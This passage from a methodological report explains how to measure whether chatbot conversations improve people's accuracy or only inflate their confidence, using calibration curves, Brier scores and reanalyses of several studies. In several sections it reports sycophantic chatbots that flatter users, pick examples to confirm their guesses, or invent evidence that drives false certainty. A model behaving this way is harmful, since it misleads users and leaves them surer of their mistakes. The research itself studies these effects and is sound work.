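With a pretest, researchers can compare the groups' average changes (a *change-score analysis*) or use regression to compare the final ratings of people who started at the same level (*pretest adjustment*). If *B* is the difference between the groups' averages before the chat and *A* is the difference afterwards, the two estimates are

change-score estimate = *A* − *B*

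adjusted estimate = *A* − *b* × *B*

Here *b* is the slope that predicts final ratings from first ratings within the groups. It is usually below 1, partly because of regression toward the mean.

With random assignment, *B* differs from zero only by chance, so both methods estimate the same effect. If the chat group starts 2 points higher than the control group by chance and finishes 5 points higher, with a slope of 0.6, the change-score estimate is 3 points and the adjusted estimate is 3.8. Adjustment is better because it allows for part of a chance lead disappearing. Adjusting the change score for the pretest gives the same estimate as adjusting the final rating.

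### Lord's paradox and heavy chatbot users

Without random assignment, the two methods can give very different answers. The psychometrician Frederic Lord described this problem, now known as *Lord's paradox*, in 1967 with an imaginary study of students' weight. On average, neither the boys nor the girls gained or lost weight over the year. One statistician compared the changes and found no difference between the boys and the girls. Another compared boys and girls who had started at the same weight and found that the boys had gained more.

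Suppose a survey measures people's certainty about their political views in January and June. Heavy chatbot users average 70 both times and light users average 50 both times. Within each group, June certainty is on average 0.6 points higher for each additional point of January certainty. The change-score estimate of heavy use's effect on certainty is 20 − 20 = 0 points, while the estimate adjusted for January certainty is 20 − 0.6 × 20 = 8 points.

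The 8-point difference comes from comparing people with the same January rating. A heavy user who answered 60 was below her group's average, so we would expect her to answer 64 in June. A light user who answered 60 was above his group's average, so we would expect him to answer 56.

At least two explanations fit these numbers. If the ratings are noisy and nobody's real certainty changed, the 8 points are an artifact of regression toward two different averages. Or the ratings may be accurate and strong certainty may normally fade. Heavy users might then have drifted from 70 to 62 without chatbots, and their conversations kept them at 70. In that case the 8 points are a real effect that doesn't appear in the change scores. The January and June ratings aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

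Statisticians have long disagreed about which method to trust. Lord himself later favoured change scores, and others have argued that the two methods answer different questions. In *Lord's 'paradox' explained*, Tennant, Tomova and colleagues (2023) argue instead that both can be used to estimate the same causal effect and that their errors usually run in opposite directions. They simulated boys and girls whose weights differed by 12 kg at both times, and set the true effect of sex on later weight at 6.0 kg for any given starting weight.

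| Method | Estimate (true effect 6.0 kg) |
|---|---|
| Change scores | 0.0 kg |
| Adjustment for one imperfect pretest | 7.8 kg |
| Adjustment for the average of two imperfect pretests | 7.0 kg |
| Adjustment for a perfectly measured pretest | 6.0 kg |

The true effect may not lie between the two estimates, even when both are reported. When the researchers added physical activity, which depended on sex and affected weight at both times, the true effect was still 6.0, but change scores still gave 0.0 and adjustment for one imperfect pretest gave 5.3. Even adjustment for a perfect pretest gave only 2.4.

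Change scores are reliable here only if heavy and light users would have changed by the same amount without chatbots, and if chatbot use had not already affected the January ratings. The second condition is very hard to defend, because heavy users were probably talking to chatbots before January. Adjusting for the January ratings does not solve this problem either. *Analyses of 'change scores' do not estimate causal effects in observational data* (2019) points out that when an exposure has already affected the pretest, adjusting for the pretest no longer gives the exposure's total effect. If two years of flattery had already made heavy users more certain by January, the adjusted estimate would leave out that earlier increase.

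*Lord's Paradox in a Continuous Setting and a Regression Artifact* shows that adjusting for an imperfect pretest can mislead in the same way when the predictor is continuous, such as hours of chatbot use per week. Using several pretest ratings reduces the error, but removing the underlying problem requires randomly varying how much people use chatbots.

A comparison of heavy and light users is easier to interpret when the chat is randomly assigned. Conlon and Schwardmann found that their ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between choices by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly and by 0.10 among everyone else (p = 0.02 for the difference). Both figures are sound estimates of the chat's effect on each group. But frequent use may not explain the difference, since the two groups may also differ in age, education or interest in the tasks.

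## Scoring confidence against known answers

A resident may be 90% confident that shop sales would fall, but the council can't tell whether that is too confident until the closures have run for a year. To score confidence now, researchers need questions with known answers. They need many of them because someone who is 90% confident should be wrong one time in ten, so a single wrong answer doesn't show overconfidence.

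### Choosing the questions

The researcher should take each answer from a source other than the chatbot, such as an official table of lake volumes, and record the source before anyone takes the test. Mistakes in the answer key make participants seem overconfident. If 5% of the key is wrong, a geographer who answers every question correctly with 99% confidence will score 95% and seem 4 points overconfident.

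When people answer in their own words, the markers shouldn't know who talked to a chatbot. In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) asked 69 trainee family doctors to diagnose twelve written cases. Two experienced doctors marked each diagnosis without knowing which experimental group the trainee was in. Their marks agreed very closely (0.96 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement), and they settled the remaining differences by discussion.

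Half the claims should be true and half false. People who believed a chatbot that endorses every claim would score 100% on a list of true claims, but only 50% on a balanced list, the same as guessing.

The questions should vary in difficulty, and checking this requires a trial run. *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* (Mizrak, Karakaya and Vatansever Durmaz, 2026) describes a test in which employees solve workplace problems after reading an AI's recommendation. After ten experts reviewed 30 scenarios and 120 employees tried them, the researchers dropped six. In the main sample of 780 employed adults in Türkiye, the share who solved a scenario ranged from 18% to 82%. Researchers should also ask the chatbot each question several times, because its answers can vary and its error rate determines what people can learn from it.

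Some questions should cover common misconceptions, such as that Sydney is Australia's capital, because an agreeable chatbot does the most damage when the user is already wrong and sure of it. The test also needs true claims that many people reject, such as that Reno, Nevada, is further west than Los Angeles. Otherwise participants may learn that every surprising claim is false. These questions can reasonably make up about a quarter of the test, and researchers should report their results separately from the rest.

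### Three kinds of overconfidence

Don Moore and Paul Healy pointed out in *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (2008) that researchers had been using the word "overconfidence" for three different errors.

- *Overestimation* is thinking that one did better than one did, such as guessing 17 right out of 20 after getting 13.
- *Overplacement* is ranking oneself too high against others, such as claiming to have beaten 70% of participants after beating half of them.
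- *Overprecision* is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. For example, a person might give ranges for the depths of twenty lakes, each of which she is 90% sure contains the true depth, and find that only ten do.

Confidence ratings for individual answers can't separate overestimation from overprecision. Someone who answers ten questions at 70% confidence has in effect predicted seven right answers. If she gets six, she was too sure of her answers (overprecision) and overestimated her score.

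Overestimation and overplacement can go in opposite directions. Moore and Healy found that on hard tests people tend to overestimate their own scores while ranking themselves below others, and that on easy tests they tend to do the reverse. They attributed this to people knowing even less about how others did than about how they did themselves. Someone who expected to get 10 right and got 4 might guess afterward that she got 5 and that others got 7. A report that chatbot users are "overconfident" should therefore specify which error they made.

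### Confidence minus accuracy

The simplest score is average confidence minus the share of right answers. A positive result means overconfidence. If people rated the probability that each claim is true, the researcher first has to convert each rating into an answer and a confidence level. A rating of 20% counts as answering "false" with 80% confidence, and a rating of 50% can count as half a right answer.

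Average overconfidence of zero doesn't prove good calibration, because a person could be 10 points underconfident when she says 60% and 10 points overconfident when she says 90%. Kuhn and colleagues addressed a similar concern by separating right and wrong diagnoses. On a scale from −1 to 1, the trainees' average overconfidence was 0.18 overall, 0.53 on cases they got wrong and −0.30 on cases they got right. But this split can't show whether someone is well calibrated, because even a perfectly calibrated person who always says 70% will look 30 points underconfident on every right answer and 70 points overconfident on every wrong one.

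A *calibration curve* avoids this by grouping answers by stated confidence. The horizontal axis is stated confidence and the vertical axis is the share of right answers. A perfectly calibrated person is right 70% of the time when she says 70%, so her points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence.

Curves drawn from few answers are very noisy. If someone's true accuracy at a given confidence level is 70%, the share she gets right has a standard error of about 14 percentage points with ten answers at that level and about 5 with a hundred. A ten-question test spread over four confidence levels leaves two or three answers per level, too few to judge one person.

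Researchers usually pool many people's answers to draw a smoother curve. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, which the analysis has to account for. A pooled curve can also lie on the diagonal when half the participants are overconfident and half are underconfident, so it doesn't show how well calibrated each person is.

### The Brier score

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score for weather forecasts that researchers now use for many kinds of probability judgment. Each answer counts as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and the *Brier score* is the average squared difference between confidence and that value. Lower scores are better. Being certain and right every time gives 0, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. Some publications use a version that is twice as large, so scores can be compared directly only if they use the same formula.

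A person can't expect to improve her Brier score by misreporting her confidence. Suppose she thinks her answer has a probability *p* of being right, but reports *q*. Her expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

She has no control over the last term, and the first is zero only if she reports *q* = *p*. If her true confidence is 70%, reporting it gives an expected penalty of 0.21, while reporting 100% gives 0.30. If researchers pay people according to their scores, each person's payment should depend only on her own score, because a prize for the best participant would encourage people to gamble on extreme answers.

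People can lower their average *unsquared* gap between confidence and outcome by overstating how sure they are. Someone who is 70% confident has an expected gap of 0.42 if she says so and 0.30 if she claims to be certain. Kuhn and colleagues and Mizrak and colleagues both report an absolute measure of this kind as an indicator of calibration.

The Brier score also splits into three parts. Let *c* be a stated level of confidence, *a*(*c*) the share of right answers at that level, and *a* the share of right answers overall. Then

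Brier score = average of (*c* − *a*(*c*))² − average of (*a*(*c*) − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*)

The first part is calibration error. The second, *resolution*, measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, and a larger value improves the score. The third, *uncertainty*, depends only on overall accuracy.

For example, two people might each get 14 of 20 questions right. One rates her confidence at 70% every time, and her Brier score is 0.21. The other says 90% on ten questions, of which he gets nine right, and 50% on the other ten, of which he gets five right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but his resolution is 0.04, so his score is 0.17. His ratings are more useful because they show which answers to check.

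### When the Brier score doesn't change

Suppose a person answers ten questions at 70% confidence before a chat and gets six right. Afterwards, she answers at 90% confidence and gets seven right.

| | Before the chat | After the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 70% |
| Average confidence | 70% | 90% |
| Overconfidence | 10 points | 20 points |
| Average unsquared gap | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Calibration error | 0.01 | 0.04 |
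| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Her overconfidence has doubled, but her accuracy has improved. Because she used only one confidence level each time, resolution is zero and the Brier score is the sum of calibration error and uncertainty. Calibration error rose by exactly as much as uncertainty fell, so the score did not change. A researcher who reported only the Brier score would conclude that the chat had no effect. One who reported only the unsquared gap between her confidence and each outcome would conclude that her judgment had clearly improved, and one who reported only overconfidence would miss that she now gets more answers right.

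No single score is enough, so a study of chatbot users should report accuracy, average confidence, the difference between them, and the Brier score with its parts. Accuracy has to be reported separately because the uncertainty part of the Brier score is the same for someone who gets 30% of answers right as for someone who gets 70% right.

Ten questions are also far too few to conclude anything about this person. A perfectly calibrated person who says 70% every time will get six or fewer right about 35% of the time. One who says 90% every time will get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time. Chance also inflates calibration error, because squaring makes errors in both directions positive. A perfectly calibrated person who answers ten questions at 70% confidence will have a calibration error of 0.021 on average, twice the figure in the "before" column.

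### Being surer when right

*Discrimination* is the tendency to be surer of right answers than of wrong ones. Researchers can measure it by subtracting a person's average confidence in her wrong answers from her average confidence in her right ones. A more common measure is the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the probability that she was surer of a randomly chosen right answer than of a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means her confidence is no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and an AUC of 1 means she was surer of every right answer than of any wrong one.

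The man who said 90% on ten questions and 50% on the other ten has an AUC of 0.74. If a chat led him to say 99% and 60% about the same answers, he would become overconfident, but his AUC would stay at 0.74. Discrimination and overconfidence therefore need separate measures. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes an experiment by Mark Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made 301 participants more confident in a chatbot's answers but no better at telling the right ones from the wrong ones.

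The AUC is undefined for someone who gets everything right or everything wrong, which is a serious problem for short tests. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment on reliance on AI assistants, used a six-question final test and excluded 64 of the 146 people in the group without AI for this reason. Across all five groups, only 401 of 704 participants had a usable AUC. The average AUC was 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with an ordinary AI assistant, and the groups did not differ significantly, but this comparison leaves out the strongest and weakest participants.

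### Why hard questions make people look overconfident

Suppose a student answers 100 geography questions at 75% confidence and gets 75 right. She is perfectly calibrated. A researcher then makes a "hard" test from 40 of those questions, including all 25 that she missed. She has 15 right answers out of 40, or 37.5%, so she seems 37.5 points overconfident. On a test made only from questions she got right, she would seem 25 points underconfident, even though her judgment is the same in all three cases.

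Researchers don't usually select questions based on the test-taker's own answers, but selecting ones that others found hard has a similar, weaker effect because people tend to miss the same questions. People are also imperfect judges of difficulty, so their confidence varies less between questions than their accuracy does. Kuhn and colleagues cite earlier studies in which confidence stayed fairly constant as difficulty varied. In their own experiment, trainees' accuracy averaged 0.42 out of 1, so some of the trainees' overconfidence may reflect the choice of cases.

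In *Designing Against Deskilling*, participants in every group predicted a lower score than they got, by 0.93 questions out of six without AI and 0.53 with an ordinary AI assistant. The groups did not differ significantly. An easy test could produce this result even among people who would overestimate their scores on a harder one.

The test is fairer if researchers draw questions at random from a defined pool. For example, they could pick random pairs from a country's fifty largest cities and ask which city in each pair is bigger. A control group that answers the same questions also helps, because the choice of questions affects both groups. But the measured effect still applies only to similar questions. If the chatbot helps people get more answers right, it makes the test easier for them, which can reduce overconfidence without improving their judgment of what they know.

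Choosing questions that the *chatbot* gets wrong has an even larger effect. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a 2026 study in which 9% of answers were right with AI advice and 27% without it, which suggests that the advice was usually wrong. The experiment shows what can happen when a chatbot fails. To estimate the effect of ordinary use, we would also need to know how often it fails on the questions people ask.

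In the same study, people could say "I don't know", and did so 3% of the time with AI and 44% without. If all these percentages refer to the full set of responses, about 48% of the answers people gave without AI were correct, compared with 9% with AI. Researchers should report accuracy both for all responses and for attempted answers only, because a chatbot can change how often people attempt an answer as well as how often they are right.

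### Estimates of AI-assisted scores

The best-known figures on how much people overestimate their performance when using a chatbot come from *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), later published as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*. In the first of two studies, 246 people attempted 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT at least once per problem. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5, an overestimate of 3.5 points that the paper rounds to four. They also believed, on average, that they had done better than 69% of the other participants, whereas accurate estimates would average about 50%.

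Most of this overconfidence existed before participants started the test. They had predicted that they would solve 16.0 problems with AI and beat 67% of the others. Working through the test with ChatGPT therefore raised their estimated score by only about half a problem. They also overrated ChatGPT, guessing that it would solve 17.7 problems alone, when it averaged 13.65 in 100 runs. Given the spread of the guesses, however, some people must have entered numbers above 20.

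The second study added a group without AI and promised extra pay for accurate estimates.

| | With ChatGPT (245 people) | Without AI (207 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Estimated score | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Confidence when right, out of 100 | 86.0 | 77.6 |
| Confidence when wrong, out of 100 | 82.6 | 73.0 |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.61 |

In the second study, people with ChatGPT scored 3.6 points higher than people without it and estimated their scores 3.5 points higher, so both groups overestimated by about the same amount. This doesn't support Koch's claim that the gap between actual and estimated scores widens with AI. The evidence for a wider gap comes from the first study, which compared its participants with 3,543 people from earlier research and used a statistical model to estimate that the bias was about twice as large with AI. The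 second study's comparison is more convincing because it recruited both groups in the same way. However, the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people without AI and only 5 of the 250 with it, mostly for finishing too quickly, which makes the groups less comparable.

The ratings of individual answers even suggest less overconfidence with AI. Weighting the table's confidence figures by accuracy gives an average confidence of about 85 with ChatGPT, where 67% of answers were right, and about 75 without it, where 49% were right. The gaps are roughly 18 and 27 points. However, the slider ran from "unsure" to "certain", so a rating of 85 doesn't necessarily mean an 85% chance of being right. The estimated scores are safer evidence because "17 out of 20" has a clear meaning.

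Fernandes and colleagues also examined the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of low scorers to overestimate themselves most. In the first study, the lowest-scoring group overestimated by 4.5 points and the highest by 1.7. Some of that difference is regression toward the mean, since bad luck can lower a person's score without lowering their estimate. After separating general bias from noise in people's self-assessments, the researchers found the effect only when people worked without AI. People who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated slightly more in both studies, with correlations of about 0.2.

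These results show that people are poor judges of how well they did with a chatbot, but not that the chatbot made them worse judges. The scores measure what the person and chatbot did together, so they don't show how well people could do alone.

### Confidence after AI advice

Mizrak and colleagues measured 780 employees' confidence after they read an AI's recommendation and made a final decision. Half of the 24 recommendations were correct. Each came with either high or low stated confidence.

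| Recommendation | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.526 | 0.632 | 0.105 | 0.198 |
| Incorrect, low confidence | 0.451 | 0.559 | 0.109 | 0.202 |
| Incorrect, high confidence | 0.404 | 0.628 | 0.224 | 0.230 |
| All 24 | 0.475 | 0.615 | 0.141 | 0.208 |

The overall Brier score of 0.208 is possible only if people were noticeably surer of their right decisions than of their wrong ones. With accuracy of 0.475, rating every decision at 0.615 would have given a worse score of 0.269. Even a constant rating of 0.475, which matches the accuracy, would have given 0.249.

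The study's other figures show that they were. If accuracy is *a*, average confidence is *m* and the average unsquared gap is *e*, then average confidence in right decisions is (*a* + *m* − *e*) / 2*a*. With the reported gap of 0.414, average confidence is about 0.71 in right decisions and 0.53 in wrong ones. If everyone had used exactly those two ratings, the Brier score would be 0.186. A plausible standard deviation of about 0.15 around those averages would raise it to 0.208. The reported score therefore fits the reported accuracy, and the other three rows pass the same check.

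The rows' weighted averages also match the overall accuracy, confidence and Brier score if seven of the twelve incorrect recommendations came with high confidence and five with low, but not if six came with each.

The figures are consistent, but they don't show that the advice inflated anyone's confidence, because the study reports no confidence ratings from before the advice and had no group without it. Each scenario also had a fixed recommendation, so the scenarios with confident wrong advice may have been harder for other reasons. The researchers tested whether the relationship between high AI confidence and accuracy differed when the advice was wrong, and the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.066).

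Other evidence makes an effect on confidence plausible. Koch describes a randomized experiment by Jingshu Li and colleagues (2025) in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI expressed, and still did after the AI was gone. Feedback on their answers reduced the effect but did not remove it. Following an AI's confidence would improve people's calibration if the AI expressed more confidence when it was right. In the scenarios Mizrak and colleagues used, it would have worsened calibration, because the seven-five split implies that seven of the twelve high-confidence recommendations were wrong.

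## Separating learning from unearned confidence

People who learn something should usually become surer of their answers, so a rise in confidence after a chat isn't a problem in itself. The rise is unearned if it is larger than the gain in accuracy could justify.

The starting levels of accuracy and confidence matter as well as the changes. A cautious nurse might get 80% of questions about drug doses right while being only 60% confident. If a chat raises her accuracy to 82% and her confidence to 78%, her confidence rises nine times as much as her accuracy, but most of that rise corrects her underconfidence, which shrinks from 20 points to 4.

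### Sorting changes by accuracy and confidence

With known-answer items at pretest and posttest, a researcher can sort the result of a chat by the direction of both changes.

| | Confidence rose | Confidence fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy rose** | Learning, plus inflation if confidence rose by more than accuracy and past it | Learning that also exposed earlier overconfidence |
| **Accuracy fell or stayed the same** | Inflation, unless people had been underconfident | New doubt, which is an improvement if people had been overconfident |

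People can improve on a second attempt just by thinking again, so researchers should subtract the control group's changes from the chat group's before sorting the remainder into learning and unearned confidence.

This works for groups but not for individuals who answer only a few questions. Someone who knows 60% of a subject and takes two equally hard ten-question tests has about a 41% chance of scoring higher on the second and the same chance of scoring lower. If her confidence rose slightly, she could land in either row of the left-hand column by luck.

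### Answers that stayed wrong

The main worry about sycophantic chatbots is that they make people surer of their mistakes. But even someone who reasons perfectly can become more confident in an answer that was wrong both before and after the chat, so a rise in confidence on such answers alone doesn't show that the added confidence is unearned.

Suppose a woman answers 100 true-or-false questions, is 60% confident each time, and gets 60 right. She then consults a source she knows to be right 70% of the time, and she applies Bayes' rule. When the source agrees with her, she becomes 78% confident. When it disagrees, she switches to the other answer with 61% confidence.

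| Her answers | Number | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 42 | 60% | 78% |
| Wrong, then right | 28 | 60% | 61% |
| Right, then wrong | 18 | 60% | 61% |
| Wrong both times | 12 | 60% | 78% |

She now gets 70 right and is 70% confident on average, so she has learned and is still perfectly calibrated. But she is 18 percentage points more confident in the 12 answers that stayed wrong. The source corrected her other 28 mistakes, so these 12 are the ones it also got wrong.

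A better check is to record the probability she now gives to each of the 40 original answers that were wrong *before* the chat. The average falls from 60% to 51% because she abandoned most of them. Apart from chance, it should fall for anyone who weighs evidence correctly. If the source had agreed with her every time and she still believed it was right 70% of the time, she would be 78% confident in all 40 mistakes. A rise like that shows that the source was worse than she thought, or that she gave it too much weight.

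### Comparing only the people who failed

The same problem affects comparisons between groups. If a researcher keeps only the people who got the answer wrong afterwards, the groups may no longer be comparable, because the chat affected who got it wrong.

Comparing confidence only among people who missed the answer can make a corrective chatbot look worse than a sycophantic one just because it helped more careful people find the answer. Suppose researchers test each chatbot on 100 people, half of them careful and half hasty. With either chatbot, careful people who miss the answer end up no surer than before, and hasty people who miss it end up 10 points surer. Nobody finds the answer with the sycophantic chatbot, but 40 careful people find it with the corrective one. Among those who missed it, confidence rises by an average of 5 points with the sycophantic chatbot and 8.3 points with the corrective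 one, because the corrective chatbot's average includes only 10 careful people alongside 50 hasty ones.

Researchers can avoid this by comparing everyone they assigned to each group, or by choosing people by their pretest answers. If they also report on the people who failed, they should say what share of each group failed, since the comparison is riskier when those shares differ widely.

### Finding the rule behind 2-4-6

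The number puzzle that Batista and Griffiths used is well suited to separating learning from unearned confidence, because every guess is either right or wrong. The researchers tested versions of the chatbot that chose sequences to fit the guess, took them from a random list or had no special instructions. They also tested one that chose sequences to contradict the guess. If someone guessed "goes up by two", it might show 2-8-14, which still obeys the true rule that all three numbers are even.

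| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The fifth version had instructions to praise the person's thinking but no instructions about sequences. Of the people who used it, 11.8% found the rule, so praise alone did not produce the lowest discovery rate.

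The clearest evidence about learning is the gap in discovery of 23.6 percentage points between the unmodified chatbot and the random list (95% confidence interval 13.2 to 34.0), although this comparison was exploratory. The gap between sequences that fit the guess and sequences that contradicted it was only 5.7 percentage points and was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). It is a little surprising that random sequences helped more than deliberately contradictory ones. One possible reason is that a sequence chosen to break one wrong rule can suggest another. For example, 2-8-14 rules out "goes up by two" but fits "goes up by the same amount each time".

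The researchers conclude that the unmodified chatbot raised confidence about as much as the one that fitted its sequences to the guess. Their equivalence test treated any difference under 11.3 points as negligible, a margin about twice the size of the unmodified chatbot's effect. The data are compatible with equal effects or with one chatbot raising confidence several points more than the other.

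They also found that, among people who had failed to find the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points for those who saw fitting sequences and fell by 15.8 for those who saw contradictory ones. These people were selected after the chat, but selection probably didn't affect the result much, because failure was common in both groups and the 26-point gap is close to the 30-point gap among everyone who gave a final rating.

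The fall of 56.8 points is harder to interpret, because people could be rating a different rule in each round and the random-list group lost the most participants before the final rating. The size of the fall also doesn't show whether people ended up too confident or not confident enough. Their final average could have been at most about 43, if everyone had started at 100, and it was probably lower. Since 29.5% of them were right, a final average near 30 would have matched their accuracy. Comparing final confidence with final accuracy in each group would settle this.

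Counting only exact discoveries also hides partial learning. Someone who moves from "goes up by two" to "even numbers in increasing order" has dropped a false restriction but still counts as wrong.

### How a user's own guess can become her evidence

Batista and Griffiths used this puzzle to test a mathematical model of how confidence can rise without learning. The model is easiest to follow with two possible rules and 100 users who all reason the same way.

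1. Each user sees 2-4-6 and gives an 80% chance to the narrow rule "even numbers going up by two" and a 20% chance to the broad rule "any even numbers". The broad rule is the true one.
2. Each user tells the chatbot a guess. The model assumes that people name a rule as often as they believe it, so 80 users name the narrow rule and 20 name the broad one.
3. The chatbot draws its next sequence from the rule that the user named. Suppose that one in ten even-number sequences happens to go up by two. All 80 users who named the narrow rule see a sequence like 8-10-12, and so do 2 of the other 20. The remaining 18 see something like 14-2-8.
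4. Each user updates as if the sequence came from the true rule, whatever that is. A sequence that goes up by two is ten times as likely under the narrow rule, so it raises the odds of that rule from 4 to 40, or about 98%. A sequence like 14-2-8 is impossible under the narrow rule and lowers its probability to zero.

After one round, 82 of the 100 users are 98% sure of the wrong, narrow rule, and 18 have rejected it. The average belief in that rule is still 80%. An unbiased chatbot would have drawn from the broad rule for everyone, so 90 users would have seen a sequence that ruled out the narrow one.

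The average stays the same because users' guesses follow their beliefs and the sequences follow those guesses. Sequences therefore appear exactly as often as the users' starting beliefs predict, so on average users can't learn anything new from them.

The result depends on step 2. If all 100 users named the rule they thought most likely, they would all see sequences that go up by two, and average belief in the wrong rule would rise to 98%. Real users who always state their favourite theory could therefore do worse as a group than the model suggests.

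In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated long conversations with a chatbot that could invent evidence. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the simulated users reached 99% confidence in a false claim within 100 rounds, even though they applied Bayes' rule perfectly to what they thought they were seeing. Restricting the chatbot to true statements and warning users about sycophancy each made this rarer, but neither prevented it entirely.

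### Students' beliefs about faulty programs

Bo and colleagues studied a more realistic task, in which 24 students each tried to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, one with a highly sycophantic chatbot and one with a less sycophantic one. Another model, which had seen the solutions, listed the students' misconceptions before their questions reached either chatbot. The less sycophantic chatbot was therefore probably better at correcting mistakes than an ordinary chatbot would be.

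Students gave twelve slider ratings from −100 to 100. The researchers reversed the sign of the ratings for false statements, so that a positive number always meant a correct belief, then averaged the twelve to get each student's *confidence-weighted accuracy*. Adjusted for students' first ratings, this average was 21.58 points lower with the more sycophantic chatbot, while the number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly (p = 0.62).

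Confidence-weighted accuracy can rise because a person has learned something or because she has become more confident in general. Suppose a student is right about eight of the twelve statements and gives every answer a strength of 40. Her score is (8 × 40 − 4 × 40) / 12, or 13.3. If a chat makes her twice as sure of everything, including her mistakes, the score doubles to 26.7 although she has learned nothing. Anyone who is right more than half the time can raise this score by becoming surer of every answer, so a higher score doesn't show better calibration.

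The researchers' other analysis helps separate learning from unearned confidence by sorting beliefs by whether they were right before the chat. Initially wrong beliefs improved significantly with the less sycophantic chatbot (p = 0.028) but not with the more sycophantic one (p = 0.77), and neither chatbot significantly changed initially right beliefs. A general rise in confidence would not produce that pattern. Some of the improvement may still be regression toward the mean, which would move wrong beliefs toward zero even without a chat. The two p-values also don't test whether the chatbots differed from each other.

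Two p-values in the main analysis don't match the standard errors printed beside them. Dividing an estimate by its standard error gives a rough check on its p-value.

| Estimate | Standard error | Ratio | Printed p-value | p-value implied by the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of sycophancy: −21.58 | 6.68 | −3.2 | below 0.0001 | about 0.001 |
| Sycophancy combined with heavy use of AI: +17.15 | 8.46 | 2.0 | below 0.02 | about 0.04 |

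The effect of sycophancy is still clear after this correction, but the other estimate, which suggests that sycophancy did less harm to students who often used AI, becomes borderline. That second estimate also affects how to read the main number. If the researchers coded light use as 0 and heavy use as 1, as is usual, the 21.58 points apply only to light users, and the estimate for heavy users is about 4.4 points. The model has no separate term for heavy use, which amounts to assuming that heavy and light users would have done equally well with the less sycophantic chatbot. A sample of 24 students is too small to rely on for the exact size of any of these effects.

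### Accuracy and certainty in economic tasks

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is much larger and includes a group that had no chat, so it can show whether using a chatbot raised both accuracy and certainty. Seven of the thirty tasks, such as working out a tax bill, had a correct answer. The table gives changes relative to the no-chat group in standard deviations, and a negative number for errors means more accurate answers.

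| Measure | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on tasks with a correct answer | −0.122 | −0.097 | 0.541 |
| The same, adjusted for person and task | −0.122 | −0.043 | 0.093 |
| Certainty on those tasks, adjusted | +0.142 | +0.169 | 0.537 |
| Certainty on the other 23 tasks, adjusted | +0.123 | +0.192 | below 0.001 |

The ordinary chatbot belongs in the cell for learning, since people who used it made smaller errors and were surer of their choices. The sycophantic chatbot raised certainty by more and reduced errors by less, but these results don't establish that sycophancy both added confidence and reduced learning. The extra certainty is statistically clear only on the 23 tasks that the researchers did not score against a correct answer. On the seven tasks where accuracy is measurable, neither the difference in certainty nor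 the difference in errors between the two chatbots is significant at the 5% level.

The adjusted figures raise a concern about the sycophantic chatbot. People who used it were clearly more confident than people who had no chat, but their errors were not significantly smaller (−0.043, with a standard error of 0.048). Without the adjustment, the improvement in accuracy is significant. Because a reasonable change in the analysis alters the conclusion, the best remedy would be to use more tasks with correct answers.

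The table also can't show whether the certainty people gained from the ordinary chatbot was justified. For the certainty question, people estimated the probability that the best decision lay within a narrow range around their choice. Where there is a correct answer, researchers can check whether it falls in that range. If people give an average probability of 70%, about 70% of their ranges should contain the answer. Researchers can compare this share between people who had a chat and people who didn't.

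### New problems, delays and explanations

Someone who answers correctly a few minutes after a chat may only be repeating what the chatbot said. To test what the person has learned, a researcher can take the chatbot away and set new problems that depend on the same idea.

Ranked-choice voting is a good subject for this, because many people have no settled view of it and its rules produce definite answers. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), a paper that had not been peer reviewed when it appeared, reports a preregistered experiment on how an AI's sycophancy and biased information affect attitudes to it. A change in attitude can't show whether someone understands the system, but a problem like this can:

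- four voters rank Ana first, Ben second and Carl third
- three voters rank Carl first, Ben second and Ana third
- two voters rank Ben first, Carl second and Ana third.

A researcher can test whether participants understand ranked-choice voting by asking who wins when Ana gets four first choices, Carl gets three, and Ben gets two, and both of Ben's voters rank Carl second. Ben has the fewest first choices, so he drops out and his two votes go to Carl, who beats Ana by five to four. Someone who remembers only that ranked-choice voting is "fairer" will probably choose Ana, who had the most first choices. If participants also say how likely their answer is to be right, the researcher can see whether a chat made them better at such problems or only surer of their answers.

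Performance with the chatbot still available is a poor measure of learning. Students in the experiment by Bo and colleagues achieved about 49% of the possible improvement in their programs with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the more sycophantic one. These results show which chatbot was the better assistant, but not how well the students could repair the next program alone.

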